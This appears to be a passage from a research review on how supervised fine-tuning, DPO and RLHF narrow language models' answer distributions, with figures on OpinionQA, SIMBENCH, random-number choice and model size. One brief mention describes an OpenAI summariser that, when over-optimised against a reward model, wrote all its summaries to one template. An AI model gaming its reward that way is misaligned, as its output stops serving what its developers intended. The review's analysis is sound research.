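| 60% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 99% |
| 60% | 30% | 39% | 49% | 96% |

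With an evenly split reference model and β = 1, the tuned model reproduces the annotators' 60/40 split. Lowering β to 0.1 raises those 1.5-to-1 odds to the tenth power, giving about 58 to 1. The entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.09 nats, although the annotators disagree as much as before.

The last row shows that preference tuning can also raise entropy. When the annotators prefer the reference model's less likely answer, a moderate β moves the model towards an even split, and only a small β moves it far enough to favour the annotators' answer. The effect on a survey question therefore depends on the reference model's answer probabilities, how strongly the annotators agreed and how heavily the developer penalised change.

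*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single answer to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. Both are right, because the proof rules out only a probability of exactly zero. It allows a 98/2 split, which a survey researcher would still call collapsed.

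### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, ask when a tuned model would give each answer as often as annotators prefer it. Without a penalty, it could do so only if the annotators were exactly tied, because otherwise the preferred answer always gets a higher reward. With the standard KL penalty, the model matches the annotators when the penalty's weight β is 1 and the reference model gives all valid answers equal probability, which no real reference model does.

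Xiao and colleagues are mainly concerned with a reference model that already strongly favours one answer. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.99 and 60 per cent of annotators prefer B. With the penalty weight β set to 1, the odds of A are 99 × 40/60, or 66 to 1, so the tuned model still gives A a probability of 0.985. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the tuned model disregards minority preferences, preference collapse. In this example the model disregards the majority preference, because the penalty preserves the reference model's near-certainty even when the reward model is perfect.

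Answers can also become narrow in a different way from the one in the table. A small β can sharpen an even split. If SFT has already narrowed the distribution, a larger β can preserve that narrowness, and someone who tested only the finished model might wrongly blame preference tuning for it.

To see whether lopsided reference models occur in practice, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of replies with Llama 2 7B and Meta's older OPT-1.3B. The reference model very often gave one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. Xiao and colleagues suggest that reply length may be the cause. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long reply is usually far less likely than a short one. This explanation doesn't apply to the letters that label survey answers, which are all one token long.

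They also tuned Llama 2 7B with ordinary RLHF at three values of β. The entropy of its written replies was 0.92 at β = 0.1, 1.01 at 0.5 and 1.05 at 1. This increase agrees with the formula, but it is small. The tuned models also stayed close to the reference model, with a KL divergence of at most 0.05, so the experiment is a weak test of heavy preference tuning.

### A preference for familiar text

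Another proposed cause of the loss of variety is typicality bias, an idea from work by Zhang and colleagues. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), annotators systematically prefer familiar text to unusual text, so the loss comes from the data and not only from the algorithm. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) credits Zhang and colleagues with identifying a root cause, while *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists typicality bias as one of several proposed causes.

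The formula for the optimum shows how such a bias would work. Suppose annotators see no difference in quality between answers but reward familiarity, and that the reward is α ln π_ref(y), so that answers the reference model finds more likely score higher. The optimum is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. The answers of the invented base model in the gun example would shift from 40, 32 and 28 per cent to about 72, 19 and 9 per cent. This would happen even if no annotator held any view about guns.

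In this simple form, the account predicts that the tuned model's most likely answer should be the same as the reference model's, because raising probabilities to a power makes the most likely answer more dominant but never replaces it. If the most likely answer does change, either the change has another cause or the annotators' sense of what is typical differs from the reference model's probabilities.

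### From written replies to answer letters

All these arguments depend on annotators having compared the answers in question, but preference data seldom contain lettered survey questions, such as a choice between "A" and "B" on gun control. They consist mostly of pairs of written replies to the kinds of requests people make of an assistant.

According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the developers of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, built its preference data from the replies of 20 other models and early versions of OLMo 2. GPT-4o scored each reply for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The developers used the reply with the highest average score as the preferred one and drew the rejected one at random from the rest.

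This procedure removes most of the 60/40 disagreement in the worked example. One judge scores the replies, and a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. If the judge consistently scored one type of reply slightly higher than another, the first type would win every comparison between them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reply that always wins has an infinite reward advantage, and no value of β would preserve a split. In practice, limited data and training keep the advantage finite, but the distribution can still sharpen much more than the judge's slight preference would suggest.

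The change in written replies affects survey answers only if it carries over to single letters. The model might have learned to favour replies with a particular political slant and apply that slant to the options. Or training might make it more confident about how to begin any reply, whatever the subject. Yang and colleagues, whom Parikh cites in a study described below, found that tuning concentrates probability most at the first positions of a reply, which is usually where a survey letter appears. The political explanation predicts a consistent change in which answers the model favours, while general confidence could concentrate probability on almost any answer.

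### How supervised fine-tuning can narrow answers

In principle, SFT preserves the variety in its training replies. But a prompt in an SFT dataset often has only one reply, and the loss on that example is lowest when the model gives that reply a probability of 1, even if another writer would have answered differently. Variety can survive if the dataset has many similar prompts with different replies. With little data or repeated passes over it, the model can instead learn to give only one answer to each question.

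*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* examines the effect of limited data where the correct amount of variety is known. The researchers invented an artificial language, trained small GPT models on samples of it and compared the models' variety with the language's own. They trained 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes. When a model started from a concentrated distribution similar to the language's, fine-tuning on limited data could leave it more concentrated than the language. The researchers say this starting point is arguably unrealistic for training from scratch but could resemble adapting an existing language model to related data.

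The way developers choose SFT examples can have a larger effect. Suppose a model splits its replies evenly between A and B, and a scoring model always rates A slightly higher. The developer samples four replies to each prompt and trains the model on the one with the highest score. That reply is B only when all four are B, which happens one time in 16. The training data are therefore 94 per cent A, and a model that matched them perfectly would have an entropy of 0.23 nats instead of 0.69. This procedure favours the higher-scored reply much as reinforcement learning or a preference loss would, though it uses neither. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 partly on highly scored model-written replies.

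*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* reports that the entropy of Alpaca's and Tulu's answers to real survey questions fell after instruction tuning alone, so RLHF is not necessary for the effect.

### Measurements after each stage

OLMo 2's developers released a copy of the model after every stage, which lets outsiders see where a change occurs. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee tested the 7-billion-parameter version on the five artificial tasks described earlier, such as simulating a fair coin. The average total variation distance from the requested distributions rose at every stage:

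| OLMo 2 7B after | Distance from the requested distributions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| base training | 0.236 | |
| SFT | 0.321 | +0.085 |
| DPO | 0.411 | +0.090 |
| reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.442 | +0.031 |

Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right, so the final stage involves no judgement of style or opinion. Each stage builds on the previous one, so the DPO figure shows only the effect of DPO on a model that had already been through SFT. DPO on the base model might have had a larger or smaller effect. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate each stage's contribution.

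Mistral 7B v0.3's developers describe its tuning as supervised, without RLHF, yet the tuned version was also much further from the targets than the base version. Further training doesn't always increase this distance. Qwen2.5-Coder's developers started with the Qwen2.5 base model and trained it on trillions more tokens of code and other text that wasn't in the form of instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203, whereas the instruction-tuned version of the same base model reached 0.540.

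Jang and colleagues also varied the amount of tuning directly. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, multiplied the difference by a number α, and added the result to the base weights. An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and values in between give a partly tuned model. An α of 1.25 makes the weight change a quarter larger than in the tuned model. The table shows the distance from the targets and the average probability of the model's most likely answer.

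| α | OLMo 2, base to SFT: distance | Top answer's probability | Qwen2.5, base to tuned: distance | Top answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.395 | 0.198 | 0.588 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.404 | 0.248 | 0.609 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.431 | 0.291 | 0.635 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.456 | 0.379 | 0.702 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.477 | 0.459 | 0.849 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.947 |

This experiment also gave every version the same plain-text prompt, which corrects a weakness of the comparison between stages. In that comparison, the base models saw three worked examples in plain text, while the tuned models saw only the question in their chat format. The change of format hardly mattered for OLMo 2 (0.317 compared with 0.321 for the SFT model), but for Qwen2.5 it removed nearly a quarter of the original gap between the base and tuned models.

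A model that followed all five instructions perfectly would give its top answers an average probability of 0.46. Qwen2.5's tuned version is far above that, so it has clearly lost spread. OLMo 2's SFT version averages 0.477, which is close to 0.46, even though its distance from the targets has grown. Part of its error may come from favouring the wrong answers, or from too much spread on some tasks and too little on others. The steady rise in distance across OLMo 2's stages therefore does not prove that entropy fell steadily.

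Studies of other tasks disagree about which stage matters most. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as naming a tree, a tool or a flower, with eight attempts at each. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the trees named. Parikh also scored intermediate versions from three open training pipelines by how unusual their answers were compared with those of the other models. SFT produced the largest single shift towards common answers, and later stages changed little. However, the score does not measure spread alone, because a model can become less unusual by switching to a popular answer as well as by varying its answers less.

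Liu, by contrast, found that SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. After tuning, all the sampled replies had essentially the same meaning on 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Parikh notes the disagreement with Liu and points out that the two studies used different measures.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) suggests that both patterns occur. It follows two lines of models, called Think and Instruct, through the same three stages and measures how much their written replies differ. Think lost most of its diversity at SFT, leaving little for DPO to remove, while Instruct lost most at DPO. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, increased the variety of meaning in Think's replies on most tasks, but on a set of school maths problems it reduced Instruct's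 diversity by an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's. A third line went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept at least 71 per cent of the base model's diversity on every task, with a median of 94 per cent.

The name of a stage is therefore a poor guide to its effect, which seems to depend more on the content of the training examples and on how much variety earlier stages have already removed. These results concern written text, where a model can vary its wording while always reaching the same conclusion, so they may not predict how training changes the entropy of the letters a model picks in a multiple-choice survey.

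Researchers also disagree about whether SFT creates the common answers or only brings them out. Fortier and colleagues, cited by Parikh, argue that SFT reveals and amplifies a convergence already present in the base model. Samanta and colleagues similarly describe SFT as selecting part of the base model's distribution, which preference tuning then narrows further.

### Number choice in 15 matched pairs

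Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, provides the most precise measurement of how tuning affects an arbitrary choice. Ansari prompted the model for a random integer between 1 and N, then calculated the probability of every integer from the model's token probabilities rather than by counting sampled replies, so the results have no sampling error. The calculation includes the probability that the model stops after writing the integer, so that the "1" at the start of "17" doesn't count as an answer of 1.

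With N = 30, the tuned model had lower entropy than the base model in all fifteen pairs that gave usable answers. The table shows the results for five pairs, converted to normalised entropy, where 1 means all 30 numbers are equally likely.

| Model | Base entropy | Tuned entropy | Base favourite | Tuned favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.99 | 0.00 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 22 | 17 |
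| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.55 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.99 | 0.76 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.98 | 0.94 | 17 | 17 |

Tuning lowered entropy in every model, but by very different amounts, even between models of similar size. The tuned version of Gemma 3 gave 17 a probability above 0.999, while tuning barely changed SmolLM2.

The most likely number changed in 12 of the 15 pairs. Many of the base models were so close to an even split that their most likely number meant little. But the base version of Qwen3 1.7B already favoured 17, with more than five times the probability it would have in an even split, and the tuned version put 99 per cent on 15. The simple version of the typicality account can't explain this, because sharpening a distribution does not change which number is most likely. Tuning also made the models avoid round numbers, which the base models did not do. Ansari concludes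 that tuning makes models concentrate their answers, but that the number they concentrate on varies between models.

The prompts differed. Base models continued a plain-text pattern with two example answers, while tuned models answered in their chat format, with "Answer:" already filled in. Jang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 suggest that format could account for some of the difference, though hardly for a fall from 0.99 to zero. The study compares only base models with final tuned models, so it doesn't show which stage caused the loss. The effect may also differ in size on opinion questions, because people have reasons for their opinions on guns or immigration that they don't have for preferring 17 to 15.

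### The dispute over text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

The question of which stage is responsible predates OpinionQA. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, reported that when text-davinci-002 was asked whether bugs are real, it replied in nearly the same words each time that there was no single answer, often with over 99 per cent probability on a token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it put much more probability on 97 than on other numbers, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42.

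The post's author later withdrew the claim that RLHF was responsible, concluding that some other training method can produce the same behaviour. The author still believed that RLHF can produce it too, and cited an OpenAI summarisation model that wrote all its summaries to one odd template after the company deliberately trained it too hard against a reward model.

A later test contradicted the original claim. Another researcher gave the same random-number prompt to text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the model did not strongly prefer 97. Across four prompts asking for a number, the base model, code-davinci-002, did not have consistently higher entropy than the two tuned models. So on at least some prompts, the RLHF model was less collapsed than the SFT model. One proposed reason is that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model close to its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning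 usually has no such penalty.

The test used only a handful of prompts, and OpenAI's interface did not return the probabilities of all the numbers. Other users objected that text-davinci-003 was clearly the narrower model at poetry, since it kept writing the same kind of poem whatever they asked for. Both observations could be correct, because a model can have many likely choices for the next word and still write the same kind of poem. Entropy at a single token would not measure that sameness.

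The dispute doesn't affect OpinionQA's measurement, because random numbers are no evidence about answers to Pew's questions. But it does weaken the inference from text-davinci-003's narrow answers to a general claim about RLHF. Text-davinci-002 could be extremely narrow without reinforcement learning, and text-davinci-003 was an improvement on that model, so part of its narrowness may have come from the earlier training. Which of the two models is narrower also seems to depend on the prompt. Santurkar and colleagues' data support the conclusion that OpenAI's full training process produced a model with narrow survey answers, but not that reinforcement learning was responsible.

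To determine which stages lower the entropy of answers to opinion questions, a study would need to measure that entropy on real survey items after each stage of one training pipeline, preferably averaging over option orders. No published study appears to have reported this, but it could be done with the OLMo 2 models that Jang and colleagues used, which are public.

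## Whether the effect depends on model size

To find out whether the entropy lost in tuning depends on model size, researchers have to compare the drop from base model to tuned model at several sizes. A trend among base models alone, or among tuned models alone, isn't enough. Suppose tuning lowers normalised entropy from 0.50 to 0.10 in a small model and from 0.90 to 0.50 in a large one. Base and tuned entropy both rise by 0.40 with size, but the drop is 0.40 in each model.

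### Base models

The models in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* range from 110 million to 175 billion parameters. When the options were in the Census Bureau's order, the entropy of the base models' answers tended to rise by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. The larger base models' answers were often split almost evenly among the options.

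The same trend appeared on every question, which suggests that it depended little on the questions themselves. Each base model had similar entropy on questions that divide Americans evenly and on questions where most Americans agree. When the researchers averaged over option orders, the trend disappeared and the entropies were near the maximum, as described earlier.

If larger models had a weaker preference for the letter "A", that alone would produce this pattern. The three hypothetical models below answer a yes-or-no question without using its content, and differ only in how strongly they prefer "A".

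| Invented model | Probability of "A" in either order | Normalised entropy in one order | Normalised entropy after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 98% | 0.14 | 1 |
| Medium | 80% | 0.72 | 1 |
| Large | 60% | 0.97 | 1 |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that small models have the strongest preference because only sufficiently large models can answer exam-style multiple-choice questions. In their follow-up with shuffled letters, the preference for a position faded more with size than the preference for a letter, which remained common in models of all sizes. They used 3,000 random arrangements per question, enough to detect weak biases, so the letter preference that persists in larger models may be weak.

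Base models of different sizes can still behave differently when the trend disappears. By the averaging identity, the small model's entropy of 1 in the table consists of 0.14 within each order and 0.86 of mutual information between answer and order. For the large model, the two parts are 0.97 and 0.03. The small model nearly always gives the same letter, while the large one spreads its probability almost evenly over the answers, whatever their order.

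Entropy cannot fall below zero, so if researchers use only one option order, tuning can lower the small model's entropy by at most 0.14, compared with 0.97 for the large model. Larger models could therefore show larger drops even if tuning did not affect them more strongly.

### The two Llama 2 pairs

The most direct evidence on the drop in entropy comes from *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which measured the base and chat versions of Llama 2 at two sizes. The drops below are calculated from the paper's published entropies.

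| Questions | Parameters | Base entropy | Tuned entropy | Drop | Drop as a share of base entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 7 billion | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 49% |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 13 billion | 1.19 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 57% |
| Personality items | 7 billion | 1.04 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 38% |
| Personality items | 13 billion | 1.22 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 40% |

Entropy drops by about 0.1 more in the larger model on both sets of questions, but for different reasons. On GlobalOpinionQA, the two base models have almost the same entropy, and the larger chat model has less than the smaller one. On the personality items, the larger chat model has more entropy than the smaller one, and the drop is bigger only because its base model had higher entropy to begin with.

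Sorensen and colleagues cite these two pairs when discussing Jensen–Shannon distances from human answers, and conclude that model size has no large effect on their results. This conclusion fits the chat models' distances better than it fits the effect of tuning. On GlobalOpinionQA, the smaller chat model was 0.56 to 0.57 from the answers of Japanese, American and German respondents, and the larger one was 0.53 to 0.55. Tuning added 0.10 to 0.13 to the distance in the smaller model and 0.15 or 0.16 in the larger. On the personality items, tuning added more in the smaller model (0.14) than in the larger (0.04).

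Two model sizes aren't enough to show whether the drop grows with model size. The larger model has less than twice as many parameters as the smaller one. Each size also has only one tuned version, so nobody knows how much the drop would vary if Meta repeated the tuning. Other differences in tuning can have effects far larger than 0.1. Alpaca and Tulu, two tuned versions of the original LLaMA, differed by 0.48 on the same GlobalOpinionQA questions.

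Testing the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models would help show whether the drop in entropy depends on size. If the increase from 0.59 to 0.68 reflected a steady rise with the logarithm of size, the drop at 70 billion parameters would be about 0.92. With a base entropy near 1.2, the chat model's entropy would then be below 0.3. If size made no difference, the drop should stay between about 0.6 and 0.7, and the chat model's entropy would be above 0.5. These predictions differ enough for one more pair to be informative, although the result would still describe only one model family.

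### Larger tuned models without their base models

Most of the experiments in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* used GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78 per cent of 200 calls. When the researchers ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52 per cent of calls. It returned 7 in 97 per cent of calls when the range was 1 to 10, and heads in 85 per cent of coin flips.

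The paper also gives GPT-4o's average total variation distance from the same five stated distributions that the researchers used for smaller models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, but it is presumably much larger than the other three models.

| Tuned model | Average distance from the stated distributions |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.54 |

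GPT-4o's average distance falls within the range of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, so small size does not explain why models collapse on this task. But the comparison could hardly have shown a stronger collapse in a larger model, because Qwen2.5 7B had already reached 0.54, the average distance for a model that always gives the most likely answer, or any one of the most likely answers if there is a tie.

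In GPT-4o the collapse is also too severe for ordinary sampling settings to undo. On some of the artificial tasks, the log-probabilities of its two leading answers differed by more than 14 nats, so one answer was over a million times as likely as the other. Jang and colleagues calculate that recovering a 70/30 split from such a gap would take a sampling temperature near 17, while OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

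The study's five other families of tuned models, including some at commercial scale, also chose certain numbers more often than others, so the behaviour is not limited to GPT-4o or to small open models. But without matching base models, these tests cannot show how much tuning reduced entropy. A large tuned model might give narrow answers because tuning narrowed them a great deal, or because its base model's answers were already fairly narrow.

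### Size and closeness to human answers

Several studies report how size changes the effect of tuning on fit, which is separate from entropy. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave a threshold of 70 billion parameters for the census, above which tuning brought answers closer to the population's. This threshold is approximate, because none of the tuned models they list has a published size between 20 billion and 70 billion, and the change could begin anywhere in that gap. The models above that gap also come from only two developers, Meta and OpenAI, and Meta's were among those pretrained with the most computing power, so size may not be the reason that tuning helped them.

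OpenAI's older models in the OpinionQA study cover a much wider range of sizes, with davinci having 500 times as many parameters as ada. For similarity to political moderates, the tuned text-ada-001 scored 0.116 below ada, and text-davinci-001 scored 0.076 below davinci. With shuffled options, the differences were 0.156 and 0.130. Tuning therefore seems to have reduced similarity more in the small model, but OpenAI did not say how it had tuned text-ada-001, and Santurkar and colleagues did not report entropies for these models. Some of the small model's loss may also come from ada's high score before tuning, since a model can score well on this measure by spreading its answers evenly across the options.

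The widest comparison within families comes from SIMBENCH, in which Hu and colleagues asked models to predict how groups of people answered questions from 20 datasets. Their score is

S = 100 × (1 − the model's distance from the human answers / an even split's distance from them),

where both distances are total variation distances. (In practice they divide by the even split's average distance over a whole dataset.) A perfect prediction scores 100, an even split scores 0, and a worse prediction scores below 0.

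| Family | Parameters | Base score | Tuned score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.84 | −12.04 | −20.88 |
| | 7 billion | 8.75 | 6.36 | −2.39 |
| | 14 billion | 11.92 | 20.75 | +8.83 |
| | 32 billion | 12.27 | 23.76 | +11.49 |
| | 72 billion | 13.34 | 27.61 | +14.27 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 2.56 | −21.36 | −23.92 |
| | 13 billion | 13.83 | 9.59 | −4.24 |
| | 32 billion | 15.90 | 18.32 | +2.42 |
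| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | −0.65 | −1.91 | −1.26 |
| | 12 billion | 7.66 | 18.62 | +10.96 |
| | 27 billion | 5.53 | 18.33 | +12.80 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 4.12 | −0.15 | −4.27 |
| | 70 billion | 1.21 | 16.56 | +15.35 |

In all four families, the smallest tuned model in the table does worse than its base model and the largest does better. Hu and colleagues say that simulation ability rises with the logarithm of size for both base and tuned models. The tuned models mostly follow that pattern, but the base models follow it less consistently. The largest base models of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 score lower than smaller ones in the same family.

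The last column does not measure a change in entropy, because only the tuned models wrote out percentages. A small tuned model may score badly because it estimates a population's answers poorly or writes percentages that don't reflect its estimate. A large one may score well because it has learned more about people, even if its own answers to the same questions would vary very little.

Hu and colleagues estimated the effect of tuning on entropy for all model sizes together, so their estimate does not show whether the loss of entropy grew with size. They found that normalised entropy was 0.11 lower in tuned models, after adjusting for model family, dataset and how much people disagreed on each question. This figure probably understates how much tuning narrowed the models' own choices, because it relies on percentages that the tuned models wrote.

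### What else changes with size

When researchers compare a small model with a large one, they usually change other things too, such as the model's generation. Sorensen and colleagues report that the gap in fit between base and tuned models more than doubled from LLaMA to Llama 2, and they associate this with more training data and a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The doubling holds when the tuned LLaMA model is Alpaca, whose distance from American answers was only 0.03 greater than LLaMA's, but not when it is Tulu, whose distance was 0.14 greater, about the same increase as in the Llama 2 pairs. The tuning recipe could therefore account for much of the apparent difference between generations.

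The tuning recipe can matter more than model size. SmolLM2 and Qwen3 both had 1.7 billion parameters in Ansari's random-number test, but tuning barely changed SmolLM2 and left Qwen3 with nearly all its probability on one number. A comparison of small models from one developer with large models from another could therefore show a trend in either direction.

Comparing models within one family reduces this problem but does not remove it. The 7 and 13 billion parameter OLMo 2 models have the release code 1124, and the 32 billion parameter model has 0325, so they may differ in data or training as well as in size. The effect of each stage also varied across these models. The table gives their scores on the same benchmark.

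| OLMo 2 model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.56 | −11.36 | −19.62 | −21.36 |
| 13 billion | 13.83 | −20.54 | 9.42 | 9.59 |
| 32 billion | 15.90 | 11.28 | 19.80 | 18.32 |

DPO lowered the smallest model's score by 8 points and raised the middle model's by 30. If DPO changed entropy as unevenly, comparing the finished models would mix the effects of size with differences SFT had already caused.

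Skill at multiple-choice questions is harder to separate from size, because it improves as models grow. A model must be able to connect each letter to the answer beside it as well as reply with a letter, and small models often fail to make that connection consistently. In SIMBENCH, the Qwen2.5 base model with half a billion parameters put about 98 per cent of its probability on the available answers, but it predicted people's answers less well than an even split across the options would.

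Ahnert and colleagues' agreement scores for tuned Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models show how that consistency changes with size. As before, a score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| How the researchers obtained the answer | 1–3 billion parameters | 7–8 billion | 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First-token probabilities, valid answers only | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
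| Choice from a fixed list of valid answers | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Written percentages | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

Three of the methods clearly improve with model size, but plain first-token probabilities, the method used for most of the entropy figures, do not. The relatively high 0.34 for the smallest models may result from selection, because the researchers left out results in which more than 10 per cent of answers were invalid.

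Answers that change with option order can distort the measured drop in entropy even after averaging over orders. If a small base model and its tuned version both choose "A" in every order, averaging makes both look evenly split, and the measured drop is zero. A large tuned model that chooses the same answer in every order, whatever its letter, keeps its low entropy after averaging and so shows a large drop. Using a single order understates the drop in small models because the base model's entropy is already low, and averaging can understate it because the tuned model's entropy stays high. Larger drops in larger models under both methods would therefore not be enough to show that tuning narrows larger models' opinions more.

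Differences in numerical precision can also affect comparisons between model sizes. To fit each model on one graphics card, Hu and colleagues stored the weights of their 70-billion-parameter base models in 4 bits each and those of smaller base models in 8 bits. In a check on two smaller models, 4-bit storage raised the distance from human answers by at most 0.01 compared with 16-bit storage. That is too little to explain the large differences between sizes in their results, but a study of small changes in entropy should use the same precision throughout.

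### A comparison that would isolate size

The cleanest test would start with base models of at least four sizes, trained on the same text, and tune them all with the same examples, preference data and training settings. The largest model should be at least ten times the size of the smallest, since the Llama 2 pairs span less than a factor of two. Repeating the tuning several times at each size would show how much the drop in entropy varies by chance. Measuring entropy after SFT and again after preference tuning would show whether size changes the effect of one stage more than the other.

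Each base model and its tuned version would then answer the same opinion questions in every option order, both with a plain prompt, and the tuned model would also answer them in its chat format. The researchers should report the average entropy within each order, the mutual information between answer and order, and the sum of the two. If tuning narrows large models' opinions more, the drop in average entropy within each order should grow with size among models whose answers don't depend on option order. If the drop grows with size only when the comparison includes small models that mostly choose by option letter, multiple-choice skill is a better explanation.

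Researchers could separate skill from size more directly by tuning copies of a large base model saved at different points in pretraining. An early copy would have as many parameters as the final model but less skill, and could be matched to a smaller, fully trained model that is equally consistent across option orders. If entropy dropped by different amounts in the early and final copies, that would suggest an effect of skill or of the extra pretraining. A difference between the early copy and the small model would be better evidence that size itself matters, although the two would still have seen different amounts of text.

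## When lower entropy brings answers closer to the public's and when it does not

How closely narrow answers match the public's depends on how much people agree. Suppose a tuned model puts 99 per cent of its probability on "yes" for a yes-or-no question. If 95 per cent of people also say "yes", the total variation distance between the model's answers and the public's is (|0.99 − 0.95| + |0.01 − 0.05|) / 2, or 0.04. For a base model that splits its probability evenly, the distance is 0.45. If people split 50/50 instead, the tuned model's distance is 0.49 and the base model's is zero.

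The tuned model also has to favour the same answer as most of the public. If it put 99 per cent on "no" when 95 per cent of the public said "yes", its distance from the public would be 0.94, more than twice that of the even split.

Suppose a question has two answers and a share p of people give the more popular one. A model that always gives the popular answer is at a distance of 1 − p from the public, and a model that splits evenly between the answers is at a distance of p − 0.5. The first model is closer when p is above 0.75, which corresponds to a normalised entropy of 0.81. If a model always gives the same answer to a given question, but picks the popular one on only a fraction q of questions, the threshold for being closer on average rises to 0.5 + 0.25/q. That is 81 per cent when q is 0.8, and 100 per cent when the model picks between the two answers at random.

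Split opinion is common in surveys. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that no answer has more than 60 per cent support in 56.8 per cent of GlobalOpinionQA's question–country pairs. Even in such pairs, a model that spreads its probability evenly can be further from the public's answers than one that puts it all on the leading answer. If people divide 60 to 40 between two of four options, the even spread is 0.50 away and the single answer is 0.40 away.

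In an ideal simulation, answers would vary more on questions where people disagree more. Current models do this poorly. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models with human annotators on scenarios such as whether to respond with empathy or detachment. Where the annotators disagreed, all 25 models chose more uniformly than the annotators did. The gap shrank for most models as human agreement rose, but it stayed considerable even on near-unanimous scenarios, especially for smaller models. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models' answers vary on the same items as people's do, and the highest correlation for any model was 0.24.

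### Agreement and disagreement in SIMBENCH

The largest test of this pattern is SIMBENCH, the benchmark on which larger tuned models outscored their base versions. Hu and colleagues assembled it from 20 datasets with participants in more than 130 countries. Besides OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, it includes surveys from Africa, Europe and Latin America, personality tests, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles and ratings of jokes. In one set of 7,167 test cases, models predict the answers of a dataset's whole pool of participants. In a second set of 6,343, they predict the answers of narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

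Of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score, 40.80 out of 100, and ten models did worse than an even split across the answer options. Hu and colleagues grouped the questions by the normalised entropy of the human answers and calculated the average change in score from base to tuned model across 13 matched pairs. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The gain shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew (r = −0.942), reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8 and became a loss beyond that.

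The zero point is close to the 0.81 in the two-answer example. This is partly a coincidence, because many SIMBENCH questions have more than two options and the base models it tests do not split their answers evenly. But it shows that a zero point near 0.8 needs no special explanation.

A regression on about 208,000 individual predictions shows the same pattern less clearly, explaining only 17 per cent of the variation in distance from the human answers. As the human answers go from unanimous to evenly split, the distance falls by 0.245 for base models and rises by 0.100 for tuned ones. The table shows expected distances, calculated from the published coefficients, for the two versions of Qwen2.5 72B on OpinionQA questions. The last column gives the distance for an even split on a question with two options.

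| Normalised entropy of human answers | Base model | Tuned model | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0 |

For this pair, the base model overtakes the tuned model at an entropy of 0.82. For the other eight pairs in the regression, the same calculation puts this point between 0.67 and 0.86. In the bottom row, the base model beats the tuned one, but an even split, which uses no information about anyone, beats both. A base model's success on the most divided questions is therefore weak evidence that it has learned how people are divided.

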